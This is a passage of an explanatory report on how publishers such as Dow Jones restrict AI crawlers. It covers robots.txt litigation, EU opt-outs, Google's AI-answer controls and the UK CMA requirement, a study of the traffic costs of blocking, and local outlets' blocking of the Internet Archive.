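2. OpenAI circumvented robots.txt. The statute defines this as descrambling, decrypting or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the owner's authority.

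### "Keep off the grass"

Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). At that stage he had to take Ziff Davis's allegations as true, so he assumed that GPTBot had ignored robots.txt and asked only whether that would violate section 1201(a).

The claim failed on the first point because a crawler needs no password, key or other step to open a page that robots.txt disallows. Stein wrote that the file no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. The crawler can enter by "impertinently disregarding the request". His view fits the robots.txt standard, which states that the rules are not access authorization.

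Ziff Davis's claim also failed on the second point, circumvention. Circumvention requires an act that disables the measure, comparable to decrypting a file or breaking into a computer, and Stein found that ignoring a robots.txt instruction is not such an act.

Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 ruling from Pennsylvania, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which a judge treated a robots.txt file as an access control. But there the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, applied the file and stopped its users from seeing the archived site. The judge also warned against extending the finding to robots.txt in general.

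Ziff Davis also asked to add new allegations that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt to block GPTBot, that OpenAI employees then found that obeying the files hindered their work, and that the company reconfigured GPTBot to bypass them. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had disabled a working control, because reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default.

Stein refused the amendment as futile on 18 December. He reasoned that robots.txt stops a bot only if the bot's creator chooses to make it comply. The control that OpenAI allegedly switched off was therefore in OpenAI's own crawler, and Ziff Davis had nothing of its own that blocked access.

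Stein issued this refusal despite again assuming that the new allegations were true, and they were about as damaging as a robots.txt case is likely to produce. If a company can advertise that it obeys robots.txt and then deliberately stop without violating section 1201(a), a company that never reads the file is surely safe from the same claim.

If ignoring robots.txt violated section 1201(a), a student or archivist whose script overlooked the file could owe at least $200 for every page it opened. That would be worse than the outcome publishers can fairly object to, which gives them a reason to replace polite requests with barriers that cost money and inconvenience readers. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post by a US law professor on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the use of section 1201(a) against scraping "overreaching" and doubts that Ziff Davis expected to win.

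Stein's decision doesn't bind other judges, and Ziff Davis may be able to appeal it later. It still matters to other publishers because Stein is also hearing The New York Times's case against OpenAI, and plaintiffs have used the same theory in several lawsuits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025). Canadian publishers make a similar claim against OpenAI in Ontario. Canada's rules on digital locks resemble the American ones, and Sookman thinks a court there might look to the US decisions.

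### Reddit, Google and a barrier that works

In 2026 two federal courts considered SearchGuard, a measure that does keep bots out. Google launched it in January 2025 to stop bots from copying its search results. It sends unfamiliar visitors a small JavaScript test, which a person's browser answers automatically and most bots fail. SerpApi, a Texas company that sells copies of Google's results, allegedly gets past SearchGuard by disguising its queries as human and by solving one test, then sharing the pass with many other machines.

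Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in Manhattan because Reddit posts appear in those results. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the complaint mentions robots.txt only as one item in a list of alleged evasions that includes false identities, hidden locations and rotating internet addresses.

On 31 July 2026 the court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. The companies had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to results that anyone may read. The court disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only for its residents, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). A barrier can therefore qualify as an access control even if it stops only bots, which is the kind of barrier a publisher with a free website needs.

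The court also allowed claims against both SerpApi, for providing the scraping tool, and the AI company Perplexity, for allegedly configuring and running the searches itself. If other courts agree, a publisher could sue a third-party scraper and some of its customers. The court found it plausible that Reddit had lost profits because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence. News Corp makes a similar argument about lost licence fees in its own cases.

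Google did worse in a case about the same system, SearchGuard. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, accepted that disguising queries and sharing solved tests would be circumvention. But she dismissed Google's claims on 20 July for two reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Many search results contain nothing that copyright protects, and where they do include a copyrighted image, Google hadn't shown that SearchGuard operated with the image owner's authority.

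Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), had described the measures in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* as protecting "others' copyrighted content". The weakness in Google's case is that this content belongs to others. SerpApi calculated that even the minimum damages would come to $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion acts of circumvention by a company with revenue of a few million dollars a year.

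Google tried again in August with a narrower complaint that relied partly on its licence from Reddit. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it on 9 November but gave Google until 30 November to amend once more or lose the case for good. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge didn't rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

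The two courts disagreed on whether Reddit's arrangement with Google authorized SearchGuard. Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement and a duty to guard against unauthorized access. It could also cite the rights its users grant it, while Google had to prove that someone else had given permission.

A newspaper that blocks bots on its own site should have neither of Google's problems, because its articles are plainly copyrightable, it normally owns them or holds rights from the writers, and it puts up the barrier itself. If Dow Jones enforced its allowlist with a server-level block and a scraper disguised itself to get through, Dow Jones would have a much better claim under section 1201(a) than its robots.txt file gives it. The Reddit and Google decisions are early, though, and neither court has held a trial on what SerpApi did.

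### Infringement, contracts and trespass

Stein's ruling on robots.txt didn't affect Ziff Davis's main claims, which are that OpenAI infringed copyright by training on its articles and reproducing them in answers. OpenAI hadn't asked him to dismiss those claims. He also let Ziff Davis pursue claims that OpenAI removed copyright information from the articles and contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The contributory infringement claim may now be harder to win, because the Supreme Court has since tightened the test for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026).

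The infringement claims will probably depend on fair use, and how a company obtained its copies can matter. In June 2025 a judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. A publisher might argue that an article taken against robots.txt resembles a pirated book. The comparison is weak for a free article that the server sends to anyone, but stronger for a subscriber-only article that a bot got by bypassing the paywall.

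Publishers can also sue for breach of contract. Online companies now cite robots.txt together with their terms of service to argue that AI companies knew they had no permission to scrape, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is your site's robots.txt giving content to AI models for free?*. Written terms can prohibit uses such as AI training, while an ordinary `Disallow` line is only a request that a bot not fetch a page.

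But a contract requires agreement, and a bot can open a public article without clicking to accept any terms. Federal copyright law can also displace a state-law claim that covers the same ground. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on that basis, and the Reddit court dismissed claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition for the same reason. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York also found that copyright law displaced the lyrics website Genius's contract claim against Google. That court's decisions matter to Dow Jones because it is suing Perplexity in Manhattan.

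Publishers might also sue under older laws on trespass and computer fraud. In 2000 eBay won an order against Bidder's Edge, whose bots visited its auction site about 100,000 times a day, by arguing that they were trespassing on its servers. That argument suits a complaint about server load better than one about copied text. In computer fraud cases, the Supreme Court has described access in terms of gates that are up or down, and robots.txt fits that description poorly if it is only a sign. Goldman's blog notes that Stein ruled only on section 1201, but adds that a scraper would cite his decision in these disputes too.

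### The European opt-out

In the European Union, a publisher can make some copying unlawful by refusing permission in the right form. Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, Directive 2019/790, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The exception doesn't apply if the copyright owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". After a valid reservation, a commercial AI developer needs a licence or another exception. Publishers can't opt out of the separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by universities and similar bodies.

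The directive doesn't mention robots.txt, so courts have had to decide what counts as a valid reservation. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court considered the question in a case that DPG Media and other Dutch publishers had brought against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company. The publishers had used robots.txt to disallow several named AI bots, including GPTBot. The court found that this didn't reserve their rights against HowardsHome, whose bot they hadn't named.

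The Amsterdam decision gives publishers a strong legal reason to disallow bots by default, because a blocklist may reserve their rights only against the companies it names.

German courts have considered whether a reservation written in ordinary prose is machine-readable. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, for copying a picture from a website whose terms of use prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, but suggested in passing that plain language might be machine-readable now that AI can understand it. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION and held that the written terms hadn't been an adequate machine-readable reservation when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

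Robots.txt should pass that test more easily, since crawlers have processed its rules automatically for decades. Many European publishers also include a legal notice in the file. Thunderbit, which sells scraping software, found 275 sites whose robots.txt files cite the directive. Most are European news sites that open the file with a notice of four to eight lines. Crawlers normally skip such notices, so the `Disallow` lines below them may matter more.

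EU rules on AI strengthen the case for following robots.txt. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting copyright holders' reservations of rights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise that their training-data crawlers will follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta declined.

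These European rules have gaps that affect Dow Jones. A court could decide that a `Disallow` line doesn't clearly reserve the right to mine a copy obtained elsewhere. The code's commitment applies to training, so it may not cover a user-triggered fetcher. A copyright claim generally depends on the law of the country where the copying took place, so a European reservation may offer little protection against a crawler that copies the Journal onto servers in Virginia.

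### The allowlist as evidence

In the United States, Dow Jones can still use its public robots.txt file to show that it refused access, which is most useful against a company that claims implied permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court held that an author had implicitly licensed Google to show stored copies of his web pages because he knew a standard tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it. In the Associated Press's 2013 case against the monitoring company Meltwater, another court refused to infer a licence from missing robots.txt rules. Because Dow Jones refuses every unlisted bot, it matters less which approach a judge follows.

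The file could also affect damages. A US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, five times the usual maximum. If Dow Jones's server logs show that a company's bot fetched robots.txt and then opened articles the file disallowed, the company would struggle to argue that it thought it had permission. A letter to the company's lawyers, like the one News Corp sent to Brave, is stronger evidence because a person has presumably read it.

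But a refusal doesn't make the copying an infringement. The Supreme Court said in 1994 that a copyright owner's refusal doesn't count against a claim of fair use. A company that reasonably believed its use was fair could also argue that it didn't infringe wilfully, even though it knew Dow Jones objected.

The list might help Dow Jones show that it controls and sells access, but its licence contracts would be much stronger evidence. The Reddit court gave weight to agreements that defined what partners could do with Reddit's data and how they had to protect it, according to internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*. A robots.txt file shows that OpenAI's bots may enter, but not what OpenAI pays, what it may do with the articles or how it must protect them. Search engines are on the list too, so a defendant could reply that Dow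 Jones also gives access for free.

If the operator of an approved bot uses pages for something Dow Jones never intended, it can point out that robots.txt allowed the bot to collect them. Dow Jones would then need a contract or separate terms to show that the permission was limited.

Another weakness is that the new file is no evidence of a refusal before May 2026. The old blocklist might even help a defendant that copied articles in 2025. Dow Jones would need dated copies of both files and logs that connect each visit to a company. That connection is hardest to prove when an AI company buys articles from a third-party scraper, because the AI company's own bots may never have requested the file.

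## Google's crawler and AI answers in search

An allowlist gives a publisher little control over how Google uses its pages. Publishers admit Googlebot, the company's search crawler, because search brings them readers. Google can then use the pages it collects both to rank links and to write AI answers. These answers appear in AI Overviews (summaries above ordinary results), AI Mode (a chatbot-like version of search) and Discover (Google's mobile feed of articles).

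A publisher can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers and lose few readers, but blocking Googlebot means giving up Google search, which few news publishers can do without even though it sends them fewer readers than before. People Inc. lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. One executive told Digiday that nearly every big publisher has now modelled the effects of leaving Google's index, a step that once looked "suicidal".

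AI answers probably explain part of the decline. In the year after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, the share of its news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69%, according to Similarweb figures in the Columbia Journalism Review. The share that led to a click therefore fell by roughly 30%, from 44% to about 31%. The figures don't separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes to Google's results page.

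### What Google's controls do

The least selective control is a `Disallow` rule for Googlebot. Google says site owners use this rule to manage crawling for Search and that AI is "built into Search", so the rule applies to both ordinary results and AI answers.

Google-Extended is narrower. It is a name that publishers can use in robots.txt, but no bot visits under it:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

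User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

With this file, Googlebot still fetches every article. The second group is a request that Google not use the articles to train its Gemini models or look them up when the Gemini assistant answers a question. Google-Extended has no user agent of its own in page requests, so a publisher's server logs look the same whether or not Google respects the rule.

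Google-Extended has never let publishers opt out of AI answers in search. Google confirmed this while those answers were still an experiment, according to Search Engine Land's *Google-Extended does not stop Google Search Generative Experience*. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that later testimony in the US antitrust case over Google's search business showed that the company could use articles in AI Overviews even if the publisher had opted out of training.

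Publishers can also limit how much text Google shows. A `nosnippet` tag removes the preview under a headline, `max-snippet` caps its length, and `data-nosnippet` hides a chosen passage. Google confirmed in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* (January 2026) that these controls also apply to AI Overviews. But a publisher that uses `nosnippet` to keep an article out of an AI answer also loses the preview in ordinary search results, which might persuade someone to click. The tag has no effect on a page that robots.txt disallows, because Googlebot has to fetch the page to read it.

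Since the summer, publishers have been able to opt out of Google's AI answers while staying in ordinary search results, using a switch in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. According to *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out won't appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features in Discover, and Google won't use its pages to support those answers. The site gets no traffic from the AI features, but Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank the site elsewhere in search.

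Google began testing the switch in June and had released it to everyone worldwide by the end of August, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*. A setting for one part of a site can override the setting for the whole site, as Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*. A newspaper that has registered its recipes and investigations as separate sections could therefore keep the recipes in AI answers and take the investigations out.

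### The UK requirement

Google built the switch under pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company without first proving that it broke the law. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June, in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must now:

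- let publishers withhold pages it collected for search from AI training and from grounding, which means using a page to write or check an answer
- show publishers how often its AI features display their links and how often people click
- tell publishers which visits came from an AI feature
- take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately, with a link to the source

Google also must not penalise a publisher for opting out, for example by lowering its rank in ordinary results. The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of these rules, and three more months to let publishers opt out page by page, according to its summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

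The order covers publishers in any country, but only for answers that Google shows to people in the UK. It includes foreign publishers because the CMA didn't want British newspapers that opted out to lose readers to foreign rivals that couldn't. The order therefore protects a New York publisher when someone searches in London but not in Chicago. Google offers the switch worldwide by choice, and could presumably change it outside the UK without the CMA's permission. The CMA did add a rule against retaliation in other countries, because publishers feared Google would downrank them abroad for opting out in the UK.

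The order doesn't require Google to remove articles that its models have already learned from. It bars Google from getting around an opt-out by, for instance, paying another company to crawl the site, but still lets it use open datasets that contain the articles. This gives publishers another reason to disallow CCBot, whose copies go into the best-known open dataset of web pages.

Publishers also can't choose between AI features. Many asked the CMA for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA thought these could work, but decided that they would burden Google and complicate the choice, and that publishers could make a meaningful decision without them.

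Many publishers would have preferred Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a publisher with an allowlist could admit one and refuse the other. The BBC argued that publishers could also watch what each crawler took, and wouldn't have to rely on Google to separate the uses "behind the scenes", according to VideoWeek (2026). The CMA judged separate crawlers about as effective as the controls it imposed, but less proportionate. It also doubted that they would be easier to trust, because somebody would still have to check that Google didn't pass pages from its search system to its AI system. That is a fair point, but separate crawlers would give publishers some evidence of their own.

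### What would opting out cost?

When the CMA announced its decision, publishers complained that they couldn't use the new right sensibly. Google had begun to report how often its AI features showed a site's links, but not how often users clicked them. "There's not enough data," Phil Andraos of Reuters Digital told Digiday, adding that Reuters could decide very quickly if it had more. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, objected that Google keeps publishers in by default. He feared that hardly any would leave and that Google would cite this as proof that publishers were happy.

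Google declined to comment to Digiday beyond its blog post. It had told the CMA that most publishers could already judge the quality of their visits by combining Search Console with their own analytics. It also opposed separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, arguing that people move between the two and the numbers would be volatile. The CMA accepted combined figures but rejected the claim that publishers already had enough information.

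By November most publishers were still waiting to test Google's AI opt-out. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). The Economist hadn't tested it either.

Google addressed much of the complaint on 1 December, when it began showing sites worldwide their clicks and click-through rates from AI features in search. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Google showed a link. Google also said that half of the sites its AI features show every day get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

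This is weaker evidence for AI answers than it sounds. The other half of the sites do the same or worse in the AI feature. The baseline is also flawed. If an AI Overview satisfies people who would otherwise have clicked an ordinary link, it lowers the site's overall rate, which makes the rate in the AI feature look better by comparison.

Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a group of sites on the first day and found that Google's claim didn't hold for most of them. Every site appeared in AI features more often than in an earlier period, but click-through rates fell for most. The gap was widest in Discover, where AI features accounted for a large share of many publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. He acknowledges that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web.

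Google's new figures show how many clicks a publisher puts at risk by opting out, but not how many it would lose. Suppose Google's report shows that a site gets 100,000 clicks a month from AI features. If the site opts out and 40,000 of those readers find its ordinary links instead, it loses 60,000 clicks. If the AI answers also become less complete without its articles, and 20,000 people who would have stopped at the answer now click through to the site, the net loss is 40,000.

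Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside an AI Overview, and Wilson-Beales notes that Google doesn't explain in its help pages whether it counts clicks on those headlines as AI clicks. Search Engine Journal has reported that a site could lose its place in that row by opting out of AI answers, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

A publisher could get a better answer by experiment. Once it can opt out page by page, which Google must allow by 3 March 2027, it could opt out a random half of its new articles and compare the total clicks each half gets from Google. The test would work for news only if the control takes effect quickly, since most articles lose their readers within days. Google told the CMA that requiring the control to act quickly would be disproportionate, and the CMA settled for requiring it to be "effective and efficient".

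Even a good experiment would measure only what happens when one publisher leaves. Google can still show an AI Overview based on other sources, which can keep readers from clicking. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* makes this the main objection to letting publishers opt out, arguing that the harm comes from Google keeping readers on its own site, which no single publisher can prevent by withdrawing. The argument is strongest for news that a dozen outlets report and weaker for an exclusive, at least until a rival rewrites it.

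Publishers that opt out of AI Overviews may also miss out on payment, because Google has threatened to exclude them from its trial AI deals, according to Press Gazette. Google could reasonably decline to pay for articles it can't use. But if it pays only publishers that have already agreed to appear, they can't withhold their articles to bargain for a better price. Letting them do so was one of the CMA's reasons for ordering an opt-out.

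### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission is examining the same problem under ordinary competition law. In 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the Commission that AI Overviews were reducing publishers' traffic, readership and revenue, and that most publishers couldn't keep their articles out without disappearing from search. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI that year, and the CMA was still following the investigation when it issued its own decision in June 2026.

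Google's worldwide switch addresses part of the Alliance's complaint, since a site can now leave AI Overviews and stay in search, but not the part about lost traffic. Forrest worries that regulators in Brussels will copy the British model, with its opt-out and incomplete data, and conclude that they need nothing tougher.

A US federal court has ruled that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, is suing Google over its AI answers, and the case was ongoing in June 2026. Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' association Digital Content Next, hopes for a court order that gives publishers a real choice about training. Penske has a harder task than British publishers had, because it must persuade a court that Google acted unlawfully.

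### Google and the Dow Jones allowlist

Published accounts of The Wall Street Journal's allowlist don't name any Google bot, though Googlebot is almost certainly on it. It isn't known whether Dow Jones also lists Google-Extended. If it doesn't, Dow Jones has presumably still refused Gemini training, because its rule for all other bots would cover Google-Extended. Google-CloudVertexBot crawls a site when the site's owner is building an AI agent with Google's tools. If a robots.txt file has no group for this bot, it follows the rules for Googlebot rather than the rule for all other bots, so Dow Jones would have to disallow it by name. Google states that disallowing it has no effect on search, so a publisher that doesn't use those tools loses nothing by doing so.

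Dow Jones would opt out of Google's AI answers through its private Search Console account, so its robots.txt file can't show whether it has done so. An outsider could only infer an opt-out if Journal articles stopped appearing in AI Overviews.

Evans's claim that third parties "must negotiate" therefore doesn't hold for Google unless Dow Jones has also used the switch. By default, Google can summarise a Journal article in an AI answer without a licence, because Dow Jones let Googlebot in for another reason. If the Journal gives Googlebot the full text of subscriber articles for search ranking, as many paywalled sites do, Google has more text to summarise than most scrapers could get.

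The allowlist may help Google against its competitors. Perplexity needs Dow Jones's permission to crawl the Journal for its answer engine, while Google already has the pages. This advantage grows as more publishers block bots by default. The CMA wants its order to reduce the advantage, and plans to treat new deals between publishers and Google as one sign of success.

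## What blocking costs in readers and in archived news

Publishers that block AI bots may lose human readers. Reuters saw no loss in its first month of blocking, but one company can't know how many visits it would have had otherwise. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) compared large publishers that blocked AI bots with others that hadn't. In their April 2026 revision, they estimate that blocking reduced these publishers' weekly visits by about 7% over the first six weeks.

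### Blockers and non-blockers

The sample consists of 30 large sites that a business database classes as newspaper publishers. It includes The Wall Street Journal and MarketWatch, but the label is loose enough to also cover ESPN and the video game site IGN. Zhao and Berman used old copies of each site's robots.txt file to find when it first disallowed an AI bot by name. Twenty-four of the 30 sites did so, mostly in 2023, and publishers generally blocked OpenAI's bots first.

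Zhao and Berman used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of blocking from the usual rise and fall of news traffic with events. They measured how traffic changed at sites that blocked AI bots, then subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't. Suppose a site's weekly visits fall by 5% after it blocks the bots, while visits to the comparison sites rise by 2%. Relative to those sites, its visits have fallen by about 7% (0.95 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.93).

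The comparison group shrinks over time as more sites block. A site that blocked in November 2023 can serve as a comparison for one that blocked in August only until November. The six sites that never blocked can serve throughout. If a publisher later lifted its block, Zhao and Berman dropped the weeks after that.

The method works only if traffic at the two groups of sites would have moved in parallel without the blocks. Nobody can observe that directly, but several checks support it:

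- **Earlier trends:** traffic at the two groups moved similarly for 24 weeks before the blocks.
- **Reasons for blocking:** a fall in a site's traffic did not predict that it would block the following week, so publishers don't seem to have blocked because they were already losing readers.
- **Other changes to robots.txt:** 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing but their rules for AI bots around that time. The other five made minor changes, none of which affected the main search crawlers.

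Zhao and Berman also ran three placebo tests, each with 50 random draws. In one, they repeated the analysis using a false blocking date for each site, taken from the weeks before its real one. If the method tended to show a fall in traffic after any date, it would show one after the false dates too. They conclude that the tests help rule out coincidental shocks to traffic.

The checks may not remove the effect of the sports calendar. Several of the 30 sites cover mainly sport, and the American football season begins in September, in the middle of the 2023 wave of blocking. If sports sites were more common in the comparison group than among the blockers, the readers they gained in autumn could make blocking appear to reduce readership more than it did.

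### About 7% fewer visits

Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with three sources of traffic data. SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate worldwide visits to websites, while Comscore records the desktop browsing of a panel of US households. The estimated effects are in natural logarithms, so −0.074 means a fall of 1 − e^−0.074, or about 7.1%.

| Traffic data | Estimate and interval | Change in weekly visits |
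|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 [−0.141, −0.007] | −7.1% (−13.2% to −0.7%) |
| Semrush | −0.069 [−0.145, 0.007] | −6.7% (−13.5% to +0.7%) |
| Comscore | −0.065 [−0.150, 0.021] | −6.3% (−13.9% to +2.1%) |

Comscore tracks people, so its similar estimate suggests that the fall in traffic is not just a drop in bot visits. But only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero, and only barely. Zhao and Berman mark that result as significant at the 1% level, although the interval corresponds to a level of about 3% if it is the usual 95% interval. The agreement among the three estimates makes an error in the traffic data less likely, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the comparison itself, because all three cover the same sites and dates.

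Other statistical methods give a wider range of estimates. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison sites to resemble the blockers more closely, estimates a fall of 8.7% in SimilarWeb's data and 1.8% in Comscore's, but both intervals include zero. An older method gives falls of between 4% and 7%, with all three intervals below zero, though it can mislead when sites block at different times. Blocking probably reduced visits to these sites, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

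The first version of the study, from December 2025 and now superseded, reported much larger falls of 23% in total traffic and 14% in human traffic. It used monthly visit data up to July 2025. For the revision, Zhao and Berman used weekly visit data and stopped before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, because the launch could itself have affected publishers' traffic. That makes the revised figure more credible, but the estimate shrank by two-thirds between versions, so it depends heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis.

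The loss may also be temporary. When Zhao and Berman followed the sites for longer, the estimates stayed negative but lost statistical significance after about 20 weeks. Readers may have come back, or the estimates may have become too noisy as more publishers blocked bots and left the comparison group. Publishers that lifted their blocks also dropped out of the data. If they had lost the most readers, the remaining sites would look better than a typical blocker.

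The study found no clear effect for smaller publishers. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, Semrush's data show a fall of 6.7% for the top 50, a fall of 3.4% for those ranked 51 to 100, and a rise of 1.7% for the rest. The interval for this last group runs from a loss of 9% to a gain of 14%. Because that range includes a 7% loss, the result does not establish that blocking is safe for small publishers.

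### Why would readers leave?

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it blocks their bots, so people see its name less and are less likely to go to its site directly. The publisher could also lose referrals from chatbots, but these were too rare before May 2024 to explain much.

In support, they note that before May 2024 publishers were losing direct visits while search visits held steady. But that decline is for the 30 sites combined, so it doesn't show that the blockers lost more direct visits than the others. Comparing direct visits alone between the two groups would be a better test.

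The timing also fits this explanation poorly. A rule against GPTBot can affect only the models that OpenAI trains afterwards, and a new model usually takes longer than six weeks to reach the public. A rule against a search crawler or a user-triggered fetcher can have an effect much sooner, but far fewer people got their news through the services that use them in 2023. The loss may be real even if this explanation is wrong, but without a convincing mechanism it is harder to predict which other publishers will have a similar loss.

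Zhao and Berman advise publishers that restrictions on access have "understated costs" and that distinctive formats may be a more reliable strategy. The evidence for distinctive formats is thin. Relative to retail websites, the 30 sites added many more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, after ChatGPT's launch. Those that added more images designed to fit different screens had somewhat better traffic trends (a correlation of 0.37), but this may be because publishers that are doing well can afford to improve their pages. Zhao and Berman accept that a publisher might reasonably give up some traffic now for a stronger position in later licensing talks, which is close to Evans's reasoning at Dow Jones.

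### Does the 7% apply to Dow Jones?

Dow Jones probably lost less than 7% of its visits by switching to an allowlist. The study measures what happened when a publisher first disallowed any AI bot, and MarketWatch was one of the 24 that did so. Any drop in visits from that first step therefore came long before May 2026 for at least one Dow Jones site. The new policy extended an existing blocklist to all the bots it had missed, and the study doesn't cover that change.

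Dow Jones also blocks different companies from those blocked by the publishers in the study. Those publishers generally blocked OpenAI first, so the 7% mostly reflects the effect of blocking the company behind the most popular chatbot. Dow Jones allows OpenAI's bots under News Corp's licence, and it still allows search crawlers. ChatGPT can therefore still cite the Journal, and so can Google's AI answers unless Dow Jones has opted out of them. If publishers lose readers because chatbots mention them less, Dow Jones's losses should come mainly from the products of companies it hasn't approved.

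On the other hand, the data is old and may understate how many readers a publisher would lose by blocking bots today, because people use chatbots and AI search far more than they did in early 2024. But chatbots send few people to the sites they cite, which limits how many visits a publisher can lose.

Visits are an imperfect measure for Dow Jones because it depends largely on subscriptions. Subscribers who open the Journal's app every morning will keep doing so whether or not Claude mentions the paper. Casual readers are easier to lose, but they bring in little money until some of them subscribe. Losing them would gradually reduce new subscriptions, an effect that six weeks of traffic data could miss.

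SimilarWeb counted about 940 million visits to the Journal's site in 2023, or about 18 million a week. A 7% fall would mean about 1.3 million fewer visits a week.

Dow Jones could have measured the effect of blocking on its own sites by changing them one at a time. If it had switched MarketWatch in May and Barron's in August, for example, it could have compared the two for three months. Because it changed all its consumer news sites in the same month, it would now have to compare them with other companies' sites.

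### Local news and the Internet Archive

Blocking also harms some people who have no part in the dispute between publishers and AI companies. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, uses bots to save pages for its Wayback Machine. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) found in May that 382 news sites disallowed at least one bot associated with the Archive. Of the 382 sites, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. Many belong to five of the country's seven largest local news publishers: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

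Deck and Tameez had counted 241 such sites in January, but the rise to 382 doesn't reflect growth alone, because they checked more sites and included more bot names the second time. Some of the 382 may not be blocking the Archive. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said the Wayback Machine doesn't use a bot called ia_archiver-web.archive.org, which Deck and Tameez counted because publishers disallow it in the belief that it belongs to the Archive. But a count of robots.txt rules misses any publisher that blocks the Archive only at the server.

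Journalists are among the people who lose most from blocking. B.J. Mendelson edits The Monroe Gazette, a newsletter covering parts of New York where many local outlets have closed. In a petition that more than 200 journalists signed, he wrote that he relies heavily on archived articles from those outlets. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, told Deck and Tameez that workarounds may exist for now, but that blocking the Archive weakens the supply of primary sources in the long run.

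The online magazine Salon announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years, and it is unclear how long its website will stay up. According to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), the Internet Archive had been saving Salon's pages for nearly three decades and could offer readers a searchable collection by more than 20,000 writers. If Salon had blocked the Archive and its site then disappeared, nobody could have gone back to save the pages. Removing a robots.txt block later doesn't recover earlier versions of pages that nobody saved.

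A struggling local newspaper is more likely than the Journal to lose everything it has published. But an outside archive is useful even when a publisher survives, because it can show an article's wording before an editor changed it.

### Why publishers refuse the Archive

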